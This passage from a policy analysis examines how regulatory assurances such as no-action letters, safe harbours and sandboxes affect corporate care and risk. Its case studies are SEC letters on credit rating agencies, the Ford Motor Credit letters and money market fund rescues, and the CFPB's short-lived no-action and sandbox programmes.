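A company can also respond to vague law by cancelling the test. Suppose the AI adviser would earn $1 million before the costs of care and accidents, and that full care leaves an expected profit of $0.38 million. Now add a 10 per cent chance that the regulator will decide the test was illegal, however carefully the company ran it, and impose a $6 million fine. The expected fine of $0.6 million turns the profit into an expected loss of $0.22 million, so the company cancels the test. A letter confirming only that the test is lawful would remove this risk and make the test worth running. The regulator could still punish carelessness, so the company would still have an incentive to take full care.

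Large companies also sometimes accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. To help explain this, Baker and Raskolnikov reason in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a rise in uncertainty may change a company's care only slightly but lowers its expected profit much more. The regulator is more likely to disapprove, and the company gains nothing from exceeding the standard by a wide margin. A regulator can therefore ask for something in return for a letter, such as accident reports or a higher standard of care.

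An assurance can also encourage a company to look for dangers. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can divert part of its budget from building a product to investigating its harms. The regulator acts only after launch and can fine the company only with proof of harm. If the regulator allows products whose dangers are unknown, finding a danger would only bring the company a fine, so it does not look. If the regulator would ban such products, evidence could keep the company's product on the market, but the company still won't look if the fine would take all the profit. Limiting the fine then gives it a reason to investigate.

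The last case supports comfort letters, but only where the company fears a ban. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a company has no reason to investigate if the regulator would have allowed the product anyway, even when the fine is zero. The power to ban a product without proof of harm would help in that situation. The claim that letters draw out information is therefore weaker for AI products that a company can launch without permission. Companies disclose their plans when they ask for a letter, but a company that has avoided looking for a danger has no findings about it to report.

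The risk of losing a valuable letter can also encourage a company to take care. Suppose the letter is worth $1 million to the company, perhaps because a partner bank insists on it, and a company that takes less than full care has a 30 per cent chance of losing it. That risk adds $0.3 million to the expected cost of no care and of basic care. If customers can still sue, the totals become $0.90 million for no care, $0.74 million for basic care and $0.56 million for full care, so full care is again the cheapest choice.

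If a safe harbour has removed the customers' claims, the threat of withdrawing the letter is too weak to make the company take care. The totals are then $0.30 million, $0.50 million and $0.50 million, and the company takes none. The chance of losing the letter would have to exceed 50 per cent to change its choice, whereas 12 per cent is enough when customers can sue. Private claims and the threat of withdrawal reinforce each other.

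The threat of losing the letter must also be believable. In the PredictIt case, the Fifth Circuit made it harder for an agency to end a letter abruptly. If similar rulings reduced the chance of losing a letter to below 12 per cent, the company in the example would return to basic care, even though its customers could still sue.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren similarly find that a company with an official approval may give up some profit to avoid a reversal. They suggest that Facebook may have limited message forwarding on WhatsApp, which reduced misinformation, partly to win goodwill from policymakers. A company can also protect itself by making a reversal more expensive. They point out that Facebook has been integrating WhatsApp with its own platform, which would make a break-up costlier.

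### Risky applicants and reluctant regulators

If companies with letters cause more harm than others, the cause could be moral hazard, in which holding a letter leads a company to take more risk. It could also be adverse selection, in which the riskier companies are the ones that apply.

Suppose a second company has a product that is twenty times safer than the AI adviser at every level of care. It takes no care, because even then its chance of causing harm is only 0.5 per cent. A letter would save it $30,000 in expected penalties, compared with $180,000 for the first company. If a request costs $50,000 in legal fees, only the more dangerous company applies. Even if that company kept taking full care, its chance of causing harm would be 1 per cent, twice the other company's. To measure moral hazard, a researcher would therefore need to know how letter holders behaved before they got their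 letters, or find a comparison group that was equally risky at the start.

Selection can also work the other way, because a company that asks for a letter or joins a sandbox has to show the regulator its plans, and a company with something to hide may prefer not to. The EU's AI Act protects sandbox participants from administrative fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. But according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), the authority could still declare that a participant has broken the law, and the exposure of shortcomings may deter applicants. This may keep out some reckless companies, but also careful ones that are unsure whether they comply. Theory alone cannot show which effect is stronger.

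A poor record may also come from the regulator's own conduct. An official who approved a test may not want to admit that the approval was a mistake, and so may let the test continue after the danger has become clear. This can happen even if the developer is as careful as before and the applicants were no riskier than other companies.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a mistaken approval can survive even if officials don't mind admitting the mistake. In their model, the regulator ends an activity only if the future harm exceeds the cost of stopping it. Suppose stopping a product would cost $5 million and letting it continue would do $4 million more harm than good. A regulator that considers only future effects will let the product continue, although it would have refused approval had it known the facts. Embarrassment makes officials even more reluctant to stop the product, because they bear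 it personally. Agencies do sometimes reverse themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 and sued the company six years later.

A regulator can also have a good reason to promise not to reconsider an approval. Ottaviani and Wickelgren identify projects that benefit society on average but that a company would abandon if the regulator could later reverse its approval. For these projects, a firm commitment may be better than a revocable one, or the regulator can promise to step in only if the harm is severe. Either promise makes the project more attractive to the company but weakens the threat of withdrawal that would have encouraged the company to take care.

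## What does the SEC's record show?

The SEC's letters are a way to check the model against events, because the agency publishes them and a few had consequences large enough for legislators and economists to examine. The best documented letters concern credit rating agencies, which grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it, and money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and which many investors treat like bank accounts.

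### How rating agencies gained an official status

In 1975 the SEC began using credit ratings in its net capital rule, which requires securities dealers to hold a cushion of capital. When dealers calculate their capital, they must subtract a percentage of the market value of the securities they own. The SEC set a smaller deduction for debt that a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" had rated investment grade, meaning fairly safe.

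The Commission did not define "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", so staff decided by letter which agencies qualified. According to the SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005), staff said in 1975 that they would raise no questions if dealers relied on Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. By 2005 they had issued no-action letters to six more agencies, but mergers had reduced the total from nine to five.

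The letters came to affect much more than the capital requirements of securities dealers, because other rule-makers used the phrase too. Money market funds could buy only debt that recognised agencies had rated in their top two grades, or unrated debt of similar quality. A company could register some kinds of debt on a shorter form if one recognised agency rated it investment grade. Congress used the phrase in laws on mortgage securities, banking and higher education, and several states used it to decide what insurance companies could invest in.

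Recognition, which came through a staff letter about dealers' capital, also protected an agency from lawsuits by investors. From 1982, only agencies without it were liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the documents for a public sale of securities.

Before issuing a letter, staff looked at an agency's finances, staffing, procedures and independence from the companies it rated. The most important test, and a hard one for newcomers, was whether the main users of ratings in the United States already regarded the agency as credible. Once an agency had its letter, however, the SEC had no formal way to monitor it. The Commission asked for public comment on this problem in 1994 and proposed a definition and an application process in 1997, but never adopted them.

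In 2002 the SEC ordered an investigation of the credit rating industry and examined each recognised agency. Agencies earned fees from the companies whose debt they rated and also sold those companies advice, which gave them a reason to rate generously. The SEC worried that they were powerful enough to press companies into paying for both services. Its examiners also struggled to get information, because no record-keeping rules fitted the business and the agencies denied that the rules for investment advisers applied to them. The agencies also argued that their constitutional right to free speech allowed them to withhold certain documents. SEC staff had been granting recognition, a valuable privilege, for 27 years without securing the right to inspect the agencies' records.

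Congress ended this arrangement with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. The SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007) put the new system into effect. An agency that wants the status must register, publish information about itself, keep records, file financial reports and control its conflicts of interest. The Act voided the old letters, though an agency that had one could keep its status while the SEC considered its application. Staff sent two more letters in May 2007, about a month before the system took full effect on 26 June.

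Six weeks after that date, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and the financial crisis reached the money markets. Rating agencies had given their highest grade, AAA, to many securities backed by risky American home loans. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform (2022) wrote in *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* that 30 to 35 per cent of AAA mortgage securities from a ten-year period had defaulted by the end of 2017. The official inquiry into the crisis called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

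The agencies issued most of the failed ratings while they held their status by letter, but the letters were probably not the main cause. The law professor Frank Partnoy has argued since 1999 that regulators turned ratings into a kind of licence. Because so many rules required a rating, sellers of debt would pay for one even if it told investors very little. The International Institute of Law and Finance's *Petition for Policy Clarification on Credit Rating Agencies* (2023), which draws heavily on his work, adds that recognised agencies became more profitable and less informative as such rules multiplied. If Partnoy is right, formally licensing the agencies would have done much the same harm, because sellers of debt would still have needed ratings.

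The choice of letters did make the agencies less accountable. A letter imposed no duty to keep records or answer questions, and it brought the exemption from expert liability. In the model's terms, a recognised agency expected to pay little to the regulator or to investors, so its reputation was the main thing it stood to lose. The agencies rated the energy company Enron as investment grade until shortly before its bankruptcy in 2001, yet they kept their dominant position. Some scholars in the 1980s and 1990s had thought that concern for reputation would be enough to keep agencies careful, because investors would stop listening to a careless one.

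Formal registration has only partly fixed the problem. SEC inspectors now examine every registered agency at least once a year and have reported serious failings, but the petitioners complain that the public reports do not name the agency responsible. So investors cannot use the findings to choose between agencies. In January 2023, when the petitioners wrote, nine agencies had registered, and Moody's and S&P still dominated the business.

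### The Ford letters and a liability that lasted less than a day

After the crisis Congress turned to the agencies' protection from lawsuits. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over false statements in the documents for a public sale of securities. They can sue the seller and any experts, such as accountants or engineers, who agreed to let the seller cite their work. Experts can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for their statements. Recognised rating agencies were exempt only because of an SEC rule, Rule 436(g). In its *Concept Release on Possible Rescission of Rule 436(g)* (2009), the SEC asked the public whether to end the exemption.

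In *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB*, Massachusetts attorney general Martha Coakley (2011) later reviewed the eleven published replies. Five came from agency employees and consultants, who opposed the change and suggested that agencies might withdraw from some markets. Two lawyers working for Moody's warned of "crushing liability". A large pension fund, two investment associations and a think tank supported the change, and some of them expected it to make agencies more diligent.

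Before the SEC had decided, Congress declared in Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law after the crisis, that Rule 436(g) "shall have no force or effect". The provision took effect on 22 July 2010.

The agencies could still avoid liability, because an expert is liable only if it has consented in writing to the use of its statement. In the days around the change, the main agencies announced that they would not consent. Sellers of ordinary corporate bonds could usually leave the rating out. But under the SEC's Regulation AB, sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans such as car loans, must disclose any rating their deal depends on. These sellers needed ratings to find buyers, and they could no longer lawfully disclose them without the agencies' consent.

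Public sales of asset-backed securities stopped on 22 July. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*, Ford's finance company had already pulled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans. The company wrote to the SEC on 22 July, and staff replied the same day that they would not recommend enforcement if the rating was left out. Ford had asked about its own deals, but staff gave the assurance to every seller of asset-backed securities. Ford then went ahead with its sale.

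Meredith Cross (2010), head of the Division of Corporation Finance, described the relief in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* as a six-month transition in which companies and agencies could adapt to the new law. Four months later, staff replaced it with a second letter, the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), which extended the relief "pending further notice". Staff explained that the agencies still refused to consent, that sellers could not make registered offerings without the relief, and that registration benefits investors.

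The best argument for the letters is that investors were better off with registered sales and no expert liability than with no registered sales. Companies could have sold the same securities privately, but with less public disclosure. *Credit rating agency reform best action no action*, a commentary in the housing finance publication HousingWire, argues that the SEC had good reason to extend the relief. The staff achieved their stated aim. In a review of its rules on asset-backed securities, the SEC (2025) described an active registered market in securities backed by car loans and credit card debt.

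Coakley thought staff had given in too quickly. The SEC could have waited for agencies and sellers to agree on a price for the new liability, or recognised new agencies that were willing to accept it. It could also have tried to exempt sellers by a formal rule, though she saw a legal risk in using that power to override a recent Act of Congress. She also objected that staff had offered no legal analysis beyond restating the requirements that sellers would now be breaking. She wrote that the letter did not change the law, but that companies often take such letters to mean that a practice is legal.

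It is uncertain what would have happened without the letters. The public market froze for only a day, so nobody found out which agency would have been first to accept the liability and charge more for its ratings. Coakley noted that earlier predictions of ruin under section 11 had proved exaggerated, since it produced no substantial recovery for thirty years. The agencies might also have gone to court. In *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010), the law firm Morgan Lewis considered it unsettled how far the constitutional protection of free speech covers ratings.

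The relief lasted because staff extended it on the ground that the rating agencies would not consent, and the agencies, which benefited from it, had no reason to consent while it was in force. In January 2022 Americans for Financial Reform and nine other organisations and individuals asked the SEC to rescind the letter. They argued that investors need private lawsuits as a remedy against inflated ratings, and that commercial considerations were again influencing how agencies graded debt. The January 2023 petition made the same request. Its signatories accepted that some agencies might refuse to rate certain deals and that the market might shrink, but they expected other agencies to consent, charge for the risk and do better work.

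The letter still appears to be in force. Harrington (2023), a long-standing critic of the agencies, treated it as current in a comment to the SEC in April 2023, and the SEC does not seem to have announced a withdrawal since. Harrington also reports that an SEC commissioner, Michael Piwowar, told a conference in 2015 that the SEC had asked Ford to send the request. Piwowar became a commissioner only in 2013, so he was not describing his own decision. But the timing fits his account, because staff already had an answer covering the whole market on the day Ford wrote.

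A no-action letter normally leaves private claims intact, but the Ford letters removed one in practice, because an agency is not liable as an expert for a rating that the seller leaves out. An investor might still sue the seller for omitting something that the rules required. In May 2011, the Second Circuit ruled that investors could not sue the agencies under the Securities Act as underwriters or as parties controlling the seller. According to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Declines to Impose Securities Act Liability Against Rating Agencies* (2011), the court left open the possibility of expert liability under the Dodd-Frank Act, the claim that the Ford letters had made unavailable for these deals.

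Other authorities could still act, since an SEC staff letter would not have bound them. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department and several states that it had defrauded investors before the crisis.

Researchers can hardly measure whether the Ford letters made ratings worse. The new liability applied to asset-backed securities for less than a day, and nobody made a public sale in that time, so there are no ratings issued under it to compare with others. The petition cites a 2015 study by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, who found that after the Dodd-Frank Act agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative. An agency that fears blame for optimism might well behave this way, much like the companies that Calfee and Craswell expected to take excessive care under vague law. But the Act changed other rules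 for the agencies at the same time. The petitioners also point out that a more recent paper assumes the Act increased the agencies' liability, although the SEC never put that part into practice.

The letters probably did less damage than critics feared, because they covered few of the kind of securities that had caused the crisis. The SEC's 2025 review found no registered sale since June 2013 of mortgage securities without the backing of a federal housing agency. Sellers often blame the SEC's demand for detailed data on every loan. They now sell these securities privately, where neither section 11 nor the Ford letter applies. The letter has mainly affected securities backed by car loans, credit card debt and similar assets.

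### Money market funds and their rescuers

SEC staff used letters differently when money market funds got into trouble. These funds kept their share price at $1 so that investors could take money out at any time without a loss. A fund's sponsor, the company that runs it, has no legal duty to make up losses, but investors expected it to. Between 1971, when the first fund opened, and September 2008, only one fund let its share price fall below $1.

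A sponsor may need the SEC's permission to rescue its own fund, because the Investment Company Act restricts dealings between the two. The restrictions are meant to stop a sponsor from using the fund to get rid of its bad assets, but they can also stop it from helping the fund. During the crisis, SEC staff removed this obstacle with no-action letters, in which they agreed not to object to support arrangements.

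Crane Data, which tracks money market funds, describes several cases in which sponsors supported their funds. In November 2007 the bank KeyCorp provided a letter of credit, a guarantee of payment, for notes held by one of the Victory funds. The notes were issued by Cheyne Finance, an investment vehicle whose credit rating had collapsed, and no longer met the SEC's quality standards for money market funds. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the sponsor of a Hartford fund that held Lehman notes promised enough cash to keep the fund's value per share above a set minimum. Crane Data counted 26 sponsors that had supported their funds, and SEC letters documented most of these rescues.

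Staff put a time limit on this relief, which they had not done in the second Ford letter. Crane Data, citing a trade newsletter, reported that sponsors could not get extensions beyond 6 November 2009. Crane Data's head, Peter Crane, thought regulators might be trying "to push the bird out of the nest". A sponsor that was not ready by then could buy the troubled notes from its fund outright.

Moral hazard would mean that the prospect of a rescue makes fund managers careless. Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2011) tested this in *Implicit Guarantees and Risk Taking*, using funds that sold shares to institutions and could buy private debt. In January 2007 there were 146 such funds, averaging $6.1 billion each. Until August 2007 they could gain little by taking risks, because even the riskiest debt they could buy paid at most 0.25 percentage points more than US Treasury bills. When the mortgage crisis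 began, that gap grew to as much as 1.25 points, so managers could earn much more by taking risks. Investors rewarded those who did, and over the next year a fund with returns one standard deviation higher than another's grew by about 0.6 per cent more each week.

Kacperczyk and Schnabl used each sponsor's equity in January 2007, roughly what the company would be worth after paying its debts, to judge which sponsors could afford a rescue. Most sponsors had chosen their corporate structure years earlier and for other reasons, so they were unlikely to have built up equity in order to let a fund gamble. Before August 2007, a sponsor's equity had no significant effect on its funds' risk. Afterwards, funds with richer sponsors took less risk on all four of the study's measures. The table shows the difference when a sponsor's equity, measured on a logarithmic scale, is one standard deviation higher.

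| Measure of risk, August 2007 to August 2008 | Difference with a richer sponsor | Size relative to the standard deviation across funds |
|---|---|---|
| **Return above Treasury bills** | 0.035 percentage points lower | 15% |
| **Share of riskier debt in the fund** | 3.4 percentage points lower | 18% |
| **Concentration in a few types of asset** | 2.7 percentage points lower | 16% |
| **Average time until the debt falls due** | 2.8 days shorter | 23% |

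Two funds illustrate the result. A small independent company with almost no equity ran the Reserve Primary Fund, while Bank of America, with equity of $57.1 billion, sponsored Columbia Cash Reserves. After August 2007 the Reserve fund raised its share of risky assets from zero to 60 per cent, and its higher returns attracted so many investors that it tripled in size to $60 billion. Columbia slightly reduced its risky assets and shrank from $30 billion to $20 billion. By the time Lehman failed, about 1 per cent of the Reserve fund was in Lehman's debt. Investors rushed to withdraw, the sponsor could not cover the loss, and the fund stopped paying out. Within a week institutions had taken more than $172 billion out of money market funds. Bank of America set aside $600 million to support its own money market funds.

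Rescues in general followed the same pattern. Kacperczyk and Schnabl used SEC letters, newspaper reports and press releases to identify which sponsors announced support in the week after Lehman's failure. Sponsors with one standard deviation more equity were 12.5 percentage points more likely to have done so. The sponsors most likely to rescue a fund had therefore taken less risk beforehand, the opposite of what a simple moral hazard story predicts.

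The explanation is that a rich sponsor expected to cover any losses with its own money and could easily see what its fund manager was buying, so it had good reason to keep the fund safe. A sponsor with no equity could not pay for a rescue, much like the start-up in the model whose assets are too small for a fine to matter. Such a sponsor gained from new investors coming in if the gamble worked and had little to lose if it failed.

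Kacperczyk and Schnabl checked in two ways whether rich sponsors had simply managed risk better. They looked at funds for individual investors, who were much less inclined to chase higher returns. If better management were the explanation, a sponsor's equity should have made a similar difference in these funds, but it made almost none. They also looked at the period after 19 September 2008, when the US Treasury announced a guarantee for all existing investments in money market funds. The public rather than the sponsor would now bear much of any loss, and the differences in risk between funds gradually disappeared.

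The study shows that an assurance need not encourage risk if it only allows a company to spend its own money. The SEC's letters did not promise public money or excuse a sponsor from any claim. The study does not isolate the letters' effect, because any sponsor could ask for one.

The rescues may still have made investors less careful. Kacperczyk and Schnabl found that investors ignored a sponsor's ability to pay when they moved money towards higher returns. They suggest that investors had seen too few losses to think about the risk. Sponsors had covered earlier losses before investors noticed them, and the SEC's staff may have helped keep investors unaware of the danger by allowing more rescues from 2007.

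Bank sponsors may also pass some of their risk to the public. In *Shadow Insurance?*, Jacewitz, Unal and Wu (2021) compared bank groups' funds with other funds before and after Lehman's failure. The bank groups' funds raised their fees by 0.066 percentage points more than the others did, almost exactly what US banks paid on average for deposit insurance in 2008. Their investors earned a return about 0.13 points lower but did not withdraw more money than investors in other funds. Jacewitz and colleagues conclude that investors were paying for the bank's implied backing. However, the bank groups paid no insurance premium and held no extra capital against this promise, and they could hope for government help if keeping it proved too expensive. The fee difference vanished after a 2016 reform let the funds' share prices move with the value of their assets.

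The two findings are compatible. A bank that expects to pay for a rescue will watch its fund more closely than a sponsor with no money, but it may still take more risk than it would if it were certain to bear the whole loss. An SEC letter permitting the rescue cannot show how much of the cost the bank would pay, so a regulator would need to look at the bank's capital as well as the fund's assets.

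### The letters that nobody remembers

These letters are well known because a financial crisis drew attention to them. Few people have reason to study a routine letter, such as one that let a director sell some shares. The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance wrote roughly a thousand letters in 1980. At that rate, it would have written some 40,000 between 1970 and 2010, so even dozens of damaging letters would be a tiny fraction of the total.

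The notorious letters also had an unusually wide reach. Staff normally answer one company about one plan, so a mistake can harm only the people who deal with that company. But dozens of laws and rules came to depend on the rating agencies' letters, and the Ford letters covered an entire market. Assurances for a whole industry are therefore likely to be more dangerous than the average letter. The recent letters on individual crypto tokens are narrower, though other companies can imitate them, and it is too early to judge their long-term effects.

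The other letters may have done harm without causing a scandal, since small losses rarely lead to lawsuits or press coverage. A researcher could learn more by tracking for several years every company that requested a letter in a given year, and comparing those that received one with those that staff refused. Lockhart's sample from 1969, with its many refusals, would have suited this design. The researcher would still have to allow for the likelihood that staff refused the riskier plans. Companies can now withdraw a request that staff have refused, so much of the comparison group is missing from the public record.

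## What did the CFPB promise, and why were its programmes withdrawn?

The CFPB tried to build a no-action letter practice like the SEC's but could not sustain it. Congress created the agency in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to protect people who use loans, cards and other consumer finance, and also told it to make room for innovation. The CFPB adopted a policy on the letters in 2016, replaced it in 2019 and cancelled it in 2022. It revived the policy in January 2025 and cancelled it again four months later. So few companies took part that nobody could measure whether the letters encouraged risk. The history is more useful for judging how far a company can rely on an assurance when an agency's leadership changes.

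### A policy for rare cases

In February 2016 the CFPB, then under director Richard Cordray, published its policy in the Federal Register (2016). Staff would state in a letter that they had "no present intention" to recommend a case against a product under particular provisions of law. They could revoke the letter at any time and for any reason, but planned to warn the company first and hear its reply.

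A company had to show that its product was likely to benefit consumers substantially and that substantial legal uncertainty was hindering the product. It also had to explain the risks candidly, disclose investigations and lawsuits over the product, and agree not to claim that the CFPB had endorsed it. Staff would consider whether the company had the money to compensate injured customers, which addresses Shavell's worry that a company with few assets has little to lose.

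The CFPB expected one to three viable applications a year. Industry groups complained that the criteria were too demanding, and one trade association advised the agency to drop the idea. Consumer groups wanted the public to have 30 days to comment on each letter, because an applicant would naturally describe its own product favourably. The CFPB refused, saying that other agencies did not do this and that a comment period would delay letters and discourage applicants.

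In almost three years the CFPB issued one letter, in September 2017, to Upstart, a company that uses AI to assess borrowers for banks. The agency later decided that it had asked applicants for too much information. The letters may also have had too little value to companies, because staff could cancel them at will and a company willing to take the legal risk could launch its product without one.

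### The broader policies of September 2019

Under a new director, Kathleen Kraninger, the CFPB issued three policies on 10 September 2019 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB finalizes product sandbox proposal and changes to trial disclosure*, 2019). The first made no-action letters easier to get. The second opened a Compliance Assistance Sandbox, whose approvals carried the safe harbours in three consumer finance laws. The third revised a trial disclosure programme, which let companies test new versions of the information they must by law give customers.

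The CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019) gave companies a firmer promise. The agency worried about "whiplash", in which some staff would give an assurance and others would later reverse it. Under the new policy, an assistant director signed on behalf of the agency, which promised not to bring a case. The promise could also cover the general ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which in 2016 staff had expected to cover only rarely. A trade association told the CFPB that most of the agency's enforcement actions relied on that ban. A letter that covered it would therefore remove most of the penalty a company might expect from the agency.

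Consumer groups and one group of state attorneys general opposed the change, partly because a product's unfair features might become apparent only later. The CFPB replied that it could end a letter if the product did not perform as the application had predicted. But it no longer expected companies to share data on how their products affected customers, and relied on the companies to report bad news. That is a weak safeguard if, as in the model by Figueroa and colleagues, a company has reason not to look for harm.

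Applicants no longer had to list investigations and lawsuits against them, because the CFPB planned to make its own checks. It reasoned that "bad actors" were the least likely companies to apply. The CFPB offered no evidence for this, and adverse selection could make such companies more likely to apply.

The table compares the three versions of the no-action policy.

| | 2016 | 2019 | January 2025 |
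|---|---|---|---|
| **Who signed** | CFPB staff | An assistant director, for the agency | The director |
| **Promise** | Staff have no present intention to recommend a case | The agency will not bring a case | The agency will not bring a case |
| **Duration** | Decided letter by letter, with a preference for limits | No limit unless the letter set one | Two years |
| **Data duties** | Staff could make data sharing a condition | Report material changes and unexpected results; no routine data | Report material changes and unexpected results; accept CFPB examinations |
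| **Grounds for ending it** | Any reason | Mainly breach of terms, unexpected results or a change in the law | The 2019 grounds, plus automatic cancellation if the product materially changed |
| **Action over past conduct** | Possible if the company gave wrong facts or broke the conditions | Only if a breach of the terms caused substantial injury | Only if a breach harmed consumers or the CFPB had granted the letter unlawfully |

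The 2025 sandbox policy required more data than the no-action policy. The CFPB wanted each approval holder to report complaint patterns, default rates or similar measures, so that it could notice a growing risk to customers.

### How many companies took part

The CFPB issued its first letter under the 2019 policy on the day the policy took effect. The housing department had requested it on behalf of more than 1,600 housing counselling agencies, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Issues First No-Action Letter Under Newly Revised Policy* (2019). In 2016 the CFPB had refused to cover companies it had not individually examined, or to let trade associations apply for their members. From 2019 a trade association or a software supplier could obtain a template, a model letter with no legal effect of its own, and each company could then apply for a letter based on it.

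The CFPB renewed Upstart's letter in November 2020 and approved Payactiv's product in its sandbox a month later. The documents in which it ended the programmes do not give the total number of participants. The best clue is PYMNTS's *Payactiv news and trends* (2022), which reported that the CFPB lost more than 20 per cent of the companies in its programmes when Upstart and Payactiv left in June 2022. If so, fewer than ten were taking part, and PYMNTS evidently did not count the housing agencies individually.

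In 2019 the CFPB expected to end letters about as rarely as other agencies did. It found more than 2,500 no-action letters on the SEC's website and more than 1,500 on the CFTC's, and calculated that each agency had withdrawn fewer than 1 per cent of its letters. Within three years the CFPB lost at least a fifth of its participants, though the two companies that left did so at their own request.

The 2025 version lasted 122 days, from 10 January to 12 May. The CFPB would have needed about half that time to collect public comments on an application, and it does not appear to have issued any letter or approval.

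### The Payactiv case

The company Payactiv lets employees draw earned wages before payday, then recovers the money from their next pay packet. If such an advance counts as credit, the Truth in Lending Act requires the provider to disclose its cost. In December 2020 the CFPB announced in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues an Approval Order* (2020) that it had given Payactiv a two-year safe harbour under the Act. The CFPB approved no other company in this business.

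On 3 June 2022 the CFPB's Enforcement Office told Payactiv that it might recommend ending the approval. The reason, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022), was that Payactiv had made public statements "wrongly suggesting" that the agency had endorsed it or its products. The CFPB wrote in 2025 that it had found evidence of this in the company's marketing materials.

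Payactiv answered on 21 June that it planned to change its fees. The approval covered only the existing product, so the CFPB would have had to review the new fees and amend the order. Payactiv asked the agency to end the approval instead. The CFPB agreed on 30 June and ended the approval immediately, six months before it would have expired. In its termination order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Earned Wage Access Firm Payactiv Loses CFPB Special Treatment* (2022), the agency recorded that the company wanted to make material changes "without CFPB review".

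Because Payactiv left voluntarily, the CFPB never had to decide whether the marketing justified ending the approval. American Banker's *CFPB terminates Payactiv's sandbox approval order* describes a disagreement between the CFPB and Payactiv over how the company had presented its products. When the CFPB (2022) announced the termination, it publicised the allegation but mentioned no fine. If the statements were misleading, the consequences for Payactiv were some bad publicity and the loss of six months' protection that it no longer wanted. It kept its safe harbour for what it had already done in good faith under the approval.

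A company can easily blur the line between an approval and an endorsement. Payactiv could truthfully tell employers that the CFPB had found its product lawful under the Truth in Lending Act, but it could not truthfully suggest that the CFPB recommended the product or had judged its fees fair. Few employees would notice the difference. Bloomberg Law's report called the approval a no-action letter, although the CFPB says nothing about legality in no-action letters.

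The CFPB had foreseen that companies might claim its endorsement, so its 2016 policy made applicants promise not to. In 2019 it dropped this promise from the no-action policy, against the advice of consumer groups. It decided to deny any endorsement in each letter instead, but customers seldom read such letters.

### The complaint about products changed after approval

In its January 2025 no-action policy, the CFPB (2025) accused companies of "bait-and-switch" tactics, in which they negotiated the terms of an assurance for one product and then materially changed the product. Its account of the earlier programmes gives one example, Upstart's lending model. Upstart had asked for its letter to cover the new model, but the CFPB did not have enough time to review the changes, so Upstart gave up the letter in June 2022 to proceed with them. Payactiv gave up its approval over new fees in the same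 month, but in the policy the CFPB criticised only the company's marketing and did not mention the fees.

Neither case fits the accusation well. By the CFPB's own account, both companies told the agency about the planned change and gave up their protection. A company that had kept quiet would have gained little, because a letter under the 2019 policy covered only the product as the company had described it. The agency could have brought a case over the changed version. It could also have brought one over past conduct if the company had broken its duty to report the change and consumers had suffered substantial injury.

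The CFPB did have a real problem, however, because a company gets much of the value of an assurance early, when it is looking for investors and business partners. Once it has them, it can leave when the terms become inconvenient. Its duty to report unexpected results ends when it leaves, so the regulator stops receiving information about the product just as the company changes it. The agency's staff have then spent time studying a version that customers no longer use.

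A company could reply that the agency was too slow. When the CFPB consulted on the 2019 policy, a trade association pointed out that machine-learning products change continuously, and suggested letting them depart slightly from the original description without a new application. The CFPB instead created a procedure for modifying letters, under which it expected to decide within 30 days. But the 30 days began only when the agency judged the application complete, so a company could still wait a long time.

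The 2025 version treated product changes more harshly, ending a letter automatically when the product materially changed unless the CFPB had approved a modification. This would have stopped a company from advertising an old assurance for a new product, but it did nothing to speed up reviews. A developer that retrains its model every month would have had to choose between waiting for the regulator and losing the letter.

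### Why the CFPB ended the programmes twice

In September 2022 the CFPB, by then under Rohit Chopra, cancelled both the no-action policy and the sandbox. The CFPB said in its *Statement on Competition and Innovation* (2022) that the policies had not advanced innovation that benefited consumers, and that they fell short on transparency and on participation by interested groups. To end them, it only had to let the clearance for their application forms expire on 30 September. US agencies need this clearance from the White House budget office to collect information from the public. The CFPB kept its programme for trial disclosures.

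The complaint about transparency was well founded, since the agency had twice declined to let the public comment on letters before it issued them. The complaint about innovation is harder to assess because the statement contains no figures and names no company. The CFPB gave examples more than two years later, when it explained why it was reviving the policies.

Those examples support the CFPB's narrower complaint that an assurance gave one company an advantage over its rivals. The agency wrote that Upstart had become a leader in its market after receiving the letter, although other companies had similar models, and that outsiders seemed to read the letter as an endorsement. Upstart went public just after the renewal, and in 2021 it arranged 1.3 million loans for its bank partners. The CFPB did not compare the products of companies with and without assurances, and with so few participants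 a comparison would have shown little.

The CFPB reissued both policies on 10 January 2025 with stricter terms. Applications would be open to public comment, and no company would receive a letter that its competitors could not also seek. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) notes that this happened ten days before a change of president, without public consultation or a separate press release. Mayer Brown's *New Action on No-Action Letters* (2025) describes it as a second chance for the letters.

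On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the agency withdrew both policies. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew many of the guidance documents the agency had issued since it began work in 2011. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 67 withdrawn documents, including the CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025).

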